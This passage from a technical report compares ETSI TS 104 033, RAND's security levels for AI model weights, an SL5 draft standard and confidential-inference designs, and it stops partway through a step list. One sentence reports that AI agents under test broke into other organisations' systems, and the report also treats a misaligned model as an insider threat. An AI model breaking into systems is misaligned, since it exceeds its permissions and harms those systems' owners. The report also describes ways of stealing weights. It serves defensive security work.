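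The requirement for isolated processing doesn't specify who must be kept out. ETSI's note on it mentions other tenants but not the host's administrator, so a designer could claim that an ordinary virtual machine conforms, even though the administrator can read its memory.

For shared accelerators, the main text requires an isolation service, but ETSI put the table's detailed duties inside an example, which is normally not binding in a standard. This looks like a formatting mistake, because the 2023 framework has the same points in its main text, but a manufacturer could use it to argue that the detailed duties are optional.

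In 2023, ETSI recommended that platforms work with a security chip such as a TPM to support remote attestation. But in the main clauses of the 2026 specification, attestation appears only in an example of how to provide secure boot, so a platform can conform without being able to prove to others what it is running. This is the most serious omission for the owner of the 140 GB model, because key release depends on that proof.

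### Two sets of hardware components

Annex B of the specification describes the hardware that would supply these properties. Most of the important components come in pairs, one for the host and one for the accelerator.

| Component | What it does | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted boot module | Holds the first code to run, protected from alteration | CPU chip; accelerator chip |
| Hardware-based root of trust | Stores measurements and reports them | Motherboard; accelerator chip or its board |
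| Hardware unique key | Generates or protects other keys | Set at the factory, one per platform and one per accelerator |
| Hardware-mediated execution environment (HMEE), ETSI's term for a TEE | Runs sensitive code out of reach of other software | Host; accelerator |
| Secure communication module | Protects traffic between the two sides | Host; accelerator |

ETSI uses "root of trust" here to mean the part that stores and reports the measurements. All checking starts from code in the boot module, so it depends on both parts. The communication modules are new since 2023 and provide the hardware for the recommended protection of the CPU-to-accelerator connection.

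Annex B was stronger in earlier drafts. According to the change history, its contents were clause 6 of the main text until January 2026, when the committee moved them to an annex. In March, two months before publication, it replaced "shall" with "should" in the annex. As a result, ETSI recommends, but does not require, that an accelerator have its own root of trust, boot module and unique key.

The change history doesn't include a reason. The change may have been a formality, because the annex is "informative" and such annexes don't normally contain requirements. ETSI also allows vendors to combine components and concedes that nobody can test the connections between them directly. But ETSI still states in the scope that the specification defines "the components to be implemented in the platform", which could mislead a buyer who reads only that section.

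### How the host and the accelerator start

For measured boot, the 2026 specification refers back to a short clause in the 2023 framework, in which the host and each accelerator start independently. Together with the component descriptions, it gives this sequence:

1. The CPU runs the first code from its boot module.
2. That code checks the firmware and starts it. The firmware starts the bootloader, which starts the operating system, with a check at each stage.
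3. The host's root of trust, often a TPM, records a measurement of each stage.
4. Each accelerator runs the first code from its own boot module and starts its own firmware.
5. The accelerator's root of trust records those measurements.
6. Software on the host, called the trust measurement module, passes measurements to the roots of trust and carries out remote attestation with them.

Keeping the two chains separate helps when the host is hostile. If the accelerator signs its own report, the host can block the report but can't change it undetected. However, the mandatory provision requires only "a secure boot mechanism" on the platform and does not mention accelerator firmware, so a server that checks its CPU firmware but not the firmware of its eight GPUs could arguably conform.

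Caliptra is one design for such a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, and chip makers can build it into CPUs, GPUs and other processors. The first code it runs is permanently fixed in the chip. This code checks the signature on Caliptra's own firmware, measures the firmware, derives a new key from the measurement and a secret unique to the chip, and then signs a certificate for that key. Altered firmware would produce a different key, so it couldn't be mistaken for the original.

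A verifier can follow the certificates from that key back to the manufacturer. Caliptra therefore combines three of ETSI's components: the boot module, the unique key, and the root of trust that stores and reports measurements. But it can report on the rest of the accelerator's firmware only if the surrounding chip passes it measurements of that firmware, so a buyer has to ask which firmware the report covers.

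### Decryption tied to one accelerator

The 2026 specification again refers to ETSI's 2023 framework for how the encryption service works. The service uses three layers of keys. The platform's unique key protects a key for each tenant, and the tenant's key protects a separate key for each model or data set. A tenant who obtains another tenant's encrypted model can't open it without that other tenant's key.

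An owner can also tie a model to one accelerator. In ETSI's example, a company trains a model in a data centre and sends the encrypted file to a smaller site at the edge of the network. The management software sends the model's key over an encrypted connection to the accelerator's TEE, which encrypts the model's key with a key unique to that accelerator. A thief who copies the stored model and its stored key to another GPU cannot decrypt either.

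When an application loads the model, the accelerator's TEE decrypts the key and passes it to an encryption module, which ETSI places in the application's container on the host and which decrypts the model there. An administrator who can read the container's memory can copy both the key and the model, and the key will work on any machine. The scheme therefore protects against theft of the files, but it protects against the administrator only if the container itself runs inside a TEE.

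ETSI upgraded this feature from "may" in 2023 to "should" in 2026 but did not add attestation to the procedure. Vendors are working on stricter schemes. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one of them, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The manifest's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it does not yet show that the scheme works on hardware.

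### A joint confidential environment, step by step

The main technical addition in 2026 is a procedure for joining a TEE on the host to one on the accelerator. ETSI describes nine steps:

1. An administrator requests a new confidential environment.
2. The platform's management software checks, for example, that enough resources are free and that the administrator has permission, and passes the request to the host's TEE.
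3. The host's TEE measures its side and creates the environment there.
4. It asks the accelerator's TEE to do the same, using the communication modules.
5. The accelerator's TEE measures its side and creates its environment.
6. It sends the measurement to the host's TEE.
7. The host's TEE verifies the measurement, by local or remote attestation.
8. If the request calls for encryption, both TEEs agree on a shared key.
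9. The host's TEE tells the management software that the environment is ready.

The host's TEE then receives data from the application and either encrypts it or flags it to keep it isolated in transit. The accelerator's communication module restores the original data and passes it to the accelerator's TEE. Results return the same way. According to ETSI, neither the root administrator nor the hypervisor's administrator can access the combined environment.

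The procedure does not fully support that claim. Encrypting the connection is optional and depends on a policy in the administrator's own request, so a malicious administrator can choose not to encrypt. Flags can still keep other software out if the hardware enforces them, but they don't protect against someone who records the signals on the PCIe connection.

The key agreement also has a gap. ETSI suggests the Diffie-Hellman method, in which each side sends the other a public value and both calculate the same secret. An eavesdropper can't calculate the secret, but an attacker who controls the connection can run a separate exchange with each side, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. The usual defence is to put the public values in the signed attestation reports, much as the prototype by Bartock and colleagues does with its public key. ETSI's procedure verifies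 the accelerator and then agrees on the key, but doesn't require any link between the two steps.

The model's owner doesn't receive any evidence either. The host's TEE checks the accelerator, and the management software receives only a notice that the work is complete. An owner who wants to check the machine before releasing a key has to add a verifier and a key broker.

Finally, the procedure covers connections between the host and its accelerators but not those between accelerators, so it does not protect the traffic between two H100s when a 140 GB model is split across them.

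This table compares the 2026 specification with the seven requirements that follow from an administrator who tries to read the weights in use.

| Requirement | In the 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| Encrypted model file, with a key only for attested hardware | Confidential storage is mandatory; a designated accelerator is recommended; attestation is absent |
| Host memory encrypted with a key that the host software never has | Isolated processing is mandatory; memory encryption is not |
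| Encrypted and authenticated link from CPU to accelerator | Protection is recommended, but isolation can take the place of encryption |
| Accelerator memory closed to the host | No specific provision |
| Protected links between accelerators | No provision |
| Signed accelerator firmware that reports its version | Secure boot is mandatory for the platform; the accelerator's own boot module and root of trust are recommended |
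| BMC and debug ports that reveal no data, and a reset that wipes memory | Closed debug ports are mandatory; wiping is absent |

None of the seven requirements is mandatory in full. The specification improves on 2023, when only signed firmware and optional file encryption were clearly covered, but a conforming platform can still let its administrator read the model weights.

### Tenants, interrupted training and recovery

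A manager on the accelerator isolates tenants from one another. An administrator first divides the chip into instances, each with a fixed amount of computing power and memory. When a tenant's application sends data, the manager finds that tenant's instance, runs the work there and returns the result. An error in one instance should not affect the others.

ETSI prefers instances with their own circuits and memory to time-sharing, in which tenants take turns using the same hardware. The isolation clause does not require the manager to wipe memory before giving it to a new tenant. ETSI now recommends making it difficult for tenants even to infer that another tenant exists, which is the closest the main clauses come to a rule on side channels. ETSI's hardware monitor could undermine this recommendation, because it still makes its readings available to applications without limiting which ones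 can see them.

Training recovery is now mandatory for platforms that train models. In the 2023 design, three monitors simultaneously watch the hardware, the operating system and the training software. When one raises an alarm, the recovery module saves the state of the run, identifies the cause, moves the job or restarts the system, and resumes training.

Saving the state after the alarm is risky. A failed accelerator may already have lost its memory contents, and if an attacker changed some weights an hour earlier, the backup will contain the changed weights. Making regular backups during the run and keeping several of them for a while would deal with both problems, but ETSI sets no backup interval and still has not specified how much work a platform may lose.

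As in 2023, ETSI recommends using the BMC, the server's small second computer, for the safe mode. An operator presses a button in the management portal, and the BMC returns the server to a predefined initial state. The BMC is separate from the main system, so it can keep working after an attacker has compromised that system. In both documents, ETSI aims to make recovery possible under any conditions short of physical destruction.

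But administrators can also access the machine through the BMC, and an intruder who controls it could block the recovery or restore an old version with a known vulnerability. A sound requirement would give the BMC its own secure boot and protect the recovery copy with a signature and a minimum version number. The specification has neither provision specifically for the BMC, and it only recommends the safe mode.

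### Links to other standards and to the law

ETSI ties the specification to two existing standards. One is EN 303 645, ETSI's baseline for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers, which covers default passwords, vulnerability reports, software updates and similar basics. The 2026 specification drops the 2023 group of hardening measures, such as removing unused modules and fixing known high-risk flaws, and relies on EN 303 645 to cover much of the same material.

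It is unclear whether EN 303 645 is binding here. ETSI states that its requirements "apply" and reprints its checklist in a normative annex, which counts towards conformance, but also lists EN 303 645 among the references that are "not required for conformance". Only two of the 14 headings in ETSI's mapping point to a clause in the new specification, and one of those is wrong in substance, because the heading on secure storage of keys and similar secrets points to a clause about backing up settings.

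The other standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), or EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles in five phases, from design to end of life. It is more about the organisations that build and run AI systems than about the machines. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* adds that national standards bodies approved it by vote, which gives it more authority than a technical specification.

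TS 104 033 "should" support EN 304 223, and another annex pairs their provisions. Some pairs make sense, such as protection of sensitive data with encryption and isolated processing, but the one for end of life does not. It matches EN 304 223's provision on proper disposal of data and models with the model bill of materials, a signed record of the data, earlier models and tests that went into a model. This record helps an investigator trace a model, but it doesn't erase anything. There is therefore still no requirement to wipe the storage to counter the 2023 threats of recovering a carelessly deleted model or data set (A5 and A12).

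No law appears to refer to TS 104 033. ETSI says the specification supports compliance with the EU AI Act, but this is ETSI's own assessment and gives a conforming product no legal advantage. Under the Act, products are presumed to comply if they follow either a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal or common specifications adopted by the European Commission. Even ETSI's standard EN 304 223 has no related directive or regulation listed in the Estonian standards body's entry for it.

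IDM reports that Australia's mandatory rules for smart devices, in force since March 2026, are based on EN 303 645. Those rules cover consumer products, not AI servers, but they show how a voluntary standard can become law. Until that happens to TS 104 033, its "shall" requirements bind only those who claim conformance or accept them in a contract.

### Flexibility and its price

There are good reasons to keep a first baseline loose. Data centres and edge sites use different hardware, CPU vendors' TEEs are mostly incompatible with each other, and many accelerators have no TEE at all. If ETSI had made hardware isolation and an encrypted CPU link mandatory, much of the equipment already in use would have failed, and its owners might have ignored the specification. Encryption can also slow a system considerably when the software is badly configured. A small company that runs its own model on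 its own server may not face a hostile administrator, and secure boot, closed debug ports and encrypted files would stop many common attacks.

Very different machines can carry the same label. Suppose one vendor's server has secure boot on the CPU, ordinary virtual machines and tenant isolation in software, while another's has TEEs on both sides, encrypted links and attestation. If both meet the remaining mandatory provisions, both can claim conformance, though only the second is designed to keep out a hostile administrator. Press coverage can also hide the difference. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists hardware-bound decryption among the protections without mentioning that it is only a recommendation.

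Test methods would narrow the gap. A tester can check whether a server refuses unsigned firmware, but there is no agreed test for "secure and isolated", and TS 104 033 does not supply one. The assessment guide under development in early 2026 is for EN 304 223 instead. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a general method for continuous conformity assessment, TS 104 008, but TS 104 033 does not refer to it. The same committee has since included test scenarios and pass/fail criteria in a new specification on deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk*.

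Tests alone would not be enough, because testers also need to know how strong an attack to try. A virtual machine may withstand another tenant but not the administrator, and a TEE that withstands the administrator may still fail against an attacker with laboratory equipment. ETSI could keep the present list as a first level and add stricter levels for stronger adversaries. Attestation and encrypted links would be mandatory at every level that treats the administrator as hostile. Small operators would still have a baseline they could meet, and the owner of a valuable model could ask for a specific higher level.

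## RAND's security levels: requirements that rise with the adversary's capability

RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, had already published a scheme with stricter levels for stronger adversaries when ETSI wrote its specification. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five classes of attacker and a security level to match each one.

RAND's report covers only the theft of weights, not tampering, sabotage or stolen training data. It focuses on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

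The levels are a guide, so they contain no "shall". RAND offers them as a starting point for a company's security team to adapt.

### Attack vectors and attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors. An attack vector here is a way of getting closer to a model's weights, even if it doesn't reach them on its own.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
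|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A back door in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training a copy on the model's answers |
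| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND found evidence of successful real-world use for most attack vectors. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts vouched for undisclosed cases.

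RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC).

| Class | Team | Time | Budget, up to | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
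| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably withstand OC3 attackers. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

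The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Planting a spy among job applicants scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so it becomes a concern at SL4.

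The cut-off is fairly lenient, because an attacker with a 10 per cent chance per attempt who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds. However, success on this scale means completing only one step of a theft, and RAND also adjusted the levels after further talks with the experts.

Some of RAND's counts are inconsistent. The count of 38 attack vectors in nine categories matches the list, but the number of experts is 32 in one chapter and 31 in another. RAND also counts eight vectors that only states are likely to be able to use, while a summary figure gives "about a dozen".

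### One threat, five requirements

RAND's security requirements depend on the attacker's capability, whereas ETSI's catalogue has a single entry for theft of the model from memory (A2), which leads to the same requirements for every attacker. The table shows how three hardware requirements change as RAND's security levels rise.

| Level | Weights in use | Exits from the machines | Hardware supply chain |
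|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | No protection; encryption only in storage and on untrusted networks | A log of who accessed the weights | Recent devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | No protection; stronger encryption elsewhere, with managed keys | Checks for stray copies on the company's network | A security review of every new supplier |
| SL3 | Dedicated machines; access only through restricted interfaces | As one option, output below about 1% of the weights a year | Reputable manufacturers; suppliers with access as secure as the company itself |
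| SL4 | Confidential computing, when available | Hardware limits on every continuous link, for example 5% a year in total | A source-code audit of all hardware |
| SL5 | A sealed module that never releases the weights, or a completely isolated network | At most 50 GB a month from an isolated network, in any form | Hardware made in-house or recommended by a highly trusted source; formal verification of key parts |

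At SL3, RAND relies mostly on software to protect weights in use. Staff can work with the model only through interfaces that make copying the weights difficult, such as one that accepts a prompt and returns the answer. An interface that returned one weight per request would not meet this requirement, because someone could repeat the request until they had all the weights.

This is weak protection against the host administrator in the 140 GB example, who controls the operating system underneath the interface. RAND puts insiders in OC3 but doesn't call for confidential computing until SL4. At SL3, it limits how many people have access and requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. That may be enough for a company that employs its own administrators. A company that rents its servers has much less control over who the administrators are, and would need confidential computing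 before SL4.

RAND attaches three conditions to confidential computing at SL4:

- The TEE must resist physical attacks, which protected GPUs did not do at the time.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

Taken literally, RAND's condition on keys rules out ordinary key release, in which the model's key comes from outside the machine. Meeting this condition removes the key store as a target, but every machine then needs its own separately encrypted copy of the model.

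For SL5, RAND proposes a device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a sealed box that banks and others use to store cryptographic keys. An HSM can sign or decrypt with a key without revealing it. Similarly, RAND's device would hold a whole model, answer prompts and allow limited fine-tuning, but its circuits would make it impossible to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND also asked for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which must be a mistake, since that standard has only four levels.

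The supply-chain column addresses the hardware Trojans that ETSI's tables omit. RAND's requirements cover the supplier's reputation at SL3 and the product itself at SL4, where RAND names GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. But audits and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a design matches its specification) examine the design, so neither would reveal a circuit added at the factory. SL5 therefore still depends on trusting the supplier not to add one, and few AI companies could avoid this by making their own accelerators.

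RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of several flaws that the defender does not.

### How long a stolen model takes to leave

Exit limits cap the amount of data that can leave the machines holding the weights. They work because large models take a long time to transfer. At 1 MB per second, one terabyte of weights takes about 11.6 days to leave, whereas a password leaves almost instantly.

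Thieves can shorten this by taking less data. Compressing a model's weights from 16 bits each to 4 cuts its size to a quarter, and RAND reports that such compressed versions still perform decently. Many models also use a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts work on each token, and RAND suggests that 25 per cent of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

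The next table applies these figures to a 1 TB model. The last column uses RAND's example for SL4, a total of 5 per cent of the weights a year, which is 50 GB.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| RAND's tenfold discount | 100 GB | 28 hours | 2 years |
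| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 15 months |

A limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices. Seventeen hours may be enough if an automatic alarm reacts to unusual traffic. It is not nearly enough against a careful state, because RAND says that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years. This is a good reason to set the limit as a percentage per year. Even the SL4 example gives only 15 months in the worst case, so a cautious company would set the limit at 5 per cent of the discounted size per year. At that rate, which is 5 GB a year, the smallest copy in the table would take 12.5 years to steal.

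At SL4, hardware must enforce the bandwidth limit, for example with a low-bandwidth cable, because an intruder who controls the server could change a limit set in software.

Some of RAND's other figures are inconsistent. At SL3 it suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the weights a year, but also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month per researcher, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. For a 1 TB model, one quota allows 1.2 per cent a year, and 50 allow 60 per cent. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove a 4-bit copy of the model in five months. A company should therefore calculate its quotas from the percentage limit.

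The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month also looks looser than the SL4 example, since it allows 12 times as much data to leave from a 1 TB model. The SL5 limit covers every route out of an isolated network, including discs and paper, and several people must approve each transfer. The SL4 limit still applies to network links. A fixed limit of 50 GB a month makes more sense for models of about 12 TB, for which it equals 5 per cent of the model's size per year.

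Exit limits protect small models much less. At 1 MB per second, an attacker could copy out the 140 GB model in 39 hours, and a 4-bit copy in under 10. RAND concedes that exit limits may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous.

The limits also restrict legitimate use. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1.6 KB per second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that allows about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps ten people reading answers at once. RAND appears to apply the limit to each protected site, so a company could serve more customers by adding sites. However, a thief could then take a different part of the model from each site.

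### Guidance since 2024 and the draft for Security Level 5

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is broader than the 2024 levels and matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life. Its page on hardware protection, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is much less useful than those levels for choosing a server. The page lists Intel's and AMD's TEEs beside AI governance software, a different kind of product, and doesn't indicate which attackers each one can withstand. It also repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", although RAND had warned two years earlier that the protected modes of GPUs were not.

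RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the 2024 method to the techniques and know-how behind a model, with 44 attack vectors and five security levels. Hardware can do less to protect these insights than to protect weights. A limit on outbound data works for weights because they are large, but RAND points out that a brief conversation can be enough to give away an insight.

The most detailed work on hardware concerns the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a preliminary draft published for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. It mainly covers the case of a company whose models are close to automating AI research, which would make the models more valuable for internal work than for sale.

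The draft divides the company's systems into two zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers and models can run experiments. It contains "weight enclaves", the only places where software has direct access to the most sensitive weights. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. Data too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

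The accelerators in an enclave need several properties that ETSI only recommends or leaves out:

- their own root of trust, with attestation that does not rely on the host
- control over their own memory, so that they can refuse the host access whatever its software does
- encrypted links to other accelerators
- protection against physical tampering wherever data are unencrypted
- a check that they run only authorised code

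Current products do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE to isolate its memory and verify code, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. No current product prevents "composition attacks" either, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to get data out. One remedy under study is for the accelerator's firmware to attest the order of tasks as well as each task. Another is to allow only large, pre-built programs that reviewers have checked separately and in combination.

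RAND relies on trusted suppliers to secure the supply chain, and the draft adds tests. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the company tests a sample to check that the host cannot access the accelerator's memory, the attestation is valid and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a missing or broken feature, but probably not a Trojan. The draft addresses that risk more directly for connections between sites, where data must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. A back door in one device then exposes only data that the other has already encrypted.

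To limit side-channel leaks, the draft also requires racks that process the most sensitive models to weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

Developers have taken part in this work. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, with a note that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement. Their participation shows interest in SL5, but it is not a claim that either company's weights have reached any particular level.

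RAND's five attacker classes consist of people, so the 2024 levels do not treat the model itself as an adversary. Thiergart and colleagues treat it as a form of insider threat, but so far they rely on defences against spies that also apply to models, and have no measures specific to misaligned models. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems, so future versions need to add such measures.

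### Cost, speed and feasibility

The higher levels are expensive. RAND's SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger, and SL4 requires about 100 people. SL5 adds armed guards at all times. RAND therefore recommends that companies match the level to the danger a model poses. A model whose weights are already public needs none of this protection.

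Slower work is a more difficult problem, because it affects the researchers who build the models. RAND admits that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, so it would break the SL3 rules. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues reply that most experiments can run in the outer zone, under looser rules. This helps people who only need the model's answers, but not those who study the weights directly.

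Training across several sites may also become impractical, because the sites have to exchange weight updates that would exceed the exit limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the updates between buildings on physical media once a day, but they call this speculative and list the problem among their open questions.

Some of RAND's experts considered exit limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that whether the limits are workable depends on the use. A limit that allows ten simultaneous readers may be acceptable for a small research team, but no public service could run on it. The SL5 draft avoids part of the conflict by concentrating on internal use, although a model's output must still leave the enclave to reach experiments outside.

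Experts were also divided on whether the top levels are achievable or even necessary. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

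The task force has the more modest aim of letting companies switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, hoped to make this possible within three years, and the 2026 draft gives 2028 or 2029. It is unclear whether suitable accelerators will exist by then, but the case for starting early is still strong because chip makers need years to add security features and cannot add them to finished silicon. Preparing for SL5 unnecessarily would waste some planning effort, but a company that needed it when nobody had asked the chip makers in time could not solve the problem quickly by spending more.

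A survey in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) gives some wider support for putting hardware first. More than 20 leaders and experts ranked work on AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. The survey is not fully independent of the 2024 report, since Nevo and Lahav worked on both. Lahav also co-founded a company that sells security assessments to AI developers.

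Companies may also adopt a cheaper substitute and call it equivalent. RAND addresses this with testing from SL3 upwards, in which an elite outside team attacks the system with access to its design and code. The failure of any one security layer counts as a failure of the whole. But RAND does not offer a compliance regime, and in the SL5 draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities.

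## Confidential inference: requirements when model owner, user and data centre do not trust one another

RAND's levels mostly concern a company that guards its weights on machines it controls. But many models run on someone else's machines, where the model's owner, the user and the data centre operator may all distrust one another. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out what the hardware and software must do in that case.

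The paper covers the model's confidentiality only during inference, when the model answers queries. It leaves out training and fine-tuning, and warns that an insecure backup of the weights could defeat all the other protections. It treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the links between accelerators. The paper offers design principles and a reference design, but no measurements or account of a working system.

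### Who hides what from whom

| Party | Wants to protect | From |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights and architecture | The user and the service provider |
| User (the "data owner") | Prompts and answers | The model owner and the service provider |
| Service provider, such as a cloud company | Its ability to assure the others that it cannot see their secrets | |

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, and if it ran at full speed, confidential inference would not need special hardware. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size. The weights, prompt and answer must therefore all be briefly readable in one place, and none of the three parties may control that place.

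The paper assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage. It treats an honest provider the same as an intruder who has taken over the provider's servers. Four hardware requirements follow from this assumption, which includes the complete takeover that ETSI put out of scope in 2023.

| Threat | Requirement |
|---|---|
| An administrator reads the memory | An isolated environment whose memory even the operating system's kernel cannot read |
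| An administrator attaches a debugger or watches performance counters | Debugging and measuring features disabled inside the environment, on the CPU and on the accelerator |
| Somebody replaces the approved program with one that copies data | A signed attestation document that identifies the running program |
| Somebody copies the encrypted weights and asks for the key | A key store that releases the key only to approved code in a TEE |

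Each requirement depends on the others. For example, if the key store releases keys to an environment in debug mode, an administrator can read the weights there without breaking the isolation.

### The program inside the TEE

These requirements keep outsiders away, but the program inside the TEE can read everyone's secrets. In the reference design, this program is a general-purpose loader that receives encrypted weights and prompts, decrypts them, runs the model and returns the answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say all parties must be able to inspect the loader's source code, which is possible because it contains no secrets of its own.

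Whoever compiles the program could add something that is not in the source, so inspecting the source is not enough. The paper's first remedy is a reproducible build, in which one party publishes the compiled program, the others build it from the same source, and everyone compares the results. If the build is not reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or adopt a program that an independent group has already checked.

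NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less demanding. It says the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network paths, logging rules and a key-release policy without unrestricted access to each other's source code, and it reserves source review for deployments that need high assurance. In NVIDIA's scheme, the model provider supplies the contents of the virtual machine, and NVIDIA lists a malicious image from that provider among the threats it does not cover. A user who sees only a matching hash can identify the program that will receive the prompt but cannot tell what the program will do with it.

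Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave a similar gap by requiring that the model owner be able to verify the program but making the user's check optional. Without that check, the user has to trust the model owner, which contradicts the paper's assumption that no party trusts another. The check should be mandatory in any system claimed to keep prompts from the model owner.

The paper also asks for defences against attempts to extract a deployed model, but its reference design contains none against extraction through ordinary queries.

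### Where the model's key is kept

The key store can be in one of three places, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic find problems with all of them.

A key service from the same cloud provider is the easiest choice, since some of these services already support attestation documents. But anyone who takes over the model owner's cloud account can edit the release policy, grant themselves access and decrypt the weights without compromising the TEE. The provider could also bypass the policy.

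If the model owner runs the key store on its own machine, the provider loses that power. The owner then has to build a secure key store, connect it over an outside network, and check attestation documents correctly. A mistake in checking the documents could let a malicious program obtain the key.

The key store can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. In the paper's interpretation, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. This is hard on some current systems because their TEEs have no permanent storage. The key exists only in encrypted memory and disappears when the machine stops, so one instance has to run all the time.

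For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key store offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This causes little disruption, because a server loads its weights once and may then run for weeks.

### One request, from start-up to reply

Suppose the 140 GB model runs on a single B200, which has room for all of it, in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The reference design and NVIDIA's descriptions of its protected GPUs together give this sequence:

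1. The hypervisor switches the GPU to confidential mode, which forces a reset. The GPU locks its memory, wipes it, and starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The host starts the confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory and records hashes of its firmware and operating system.
3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a session key with the GPU, using a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
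4. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and hashes of its firmware. A verifier, usually NVIDIA's attestation service, checks the signature, confirms that the GPU's certificate is still valid, and compares the hashes with reference values.
5. If the GPU passes, software in the virtual machine marks it as ready. Until then, the driver refuses to give it any work.
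6. The loader obtains the model's key from the key store, using a temporary public key inside the CPU's attestation document, as in the prototype by Bartock and colleagues.
7. The loader fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them. It encrypts them again with the session key and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU copies them and decrypts them into its own protected memory.
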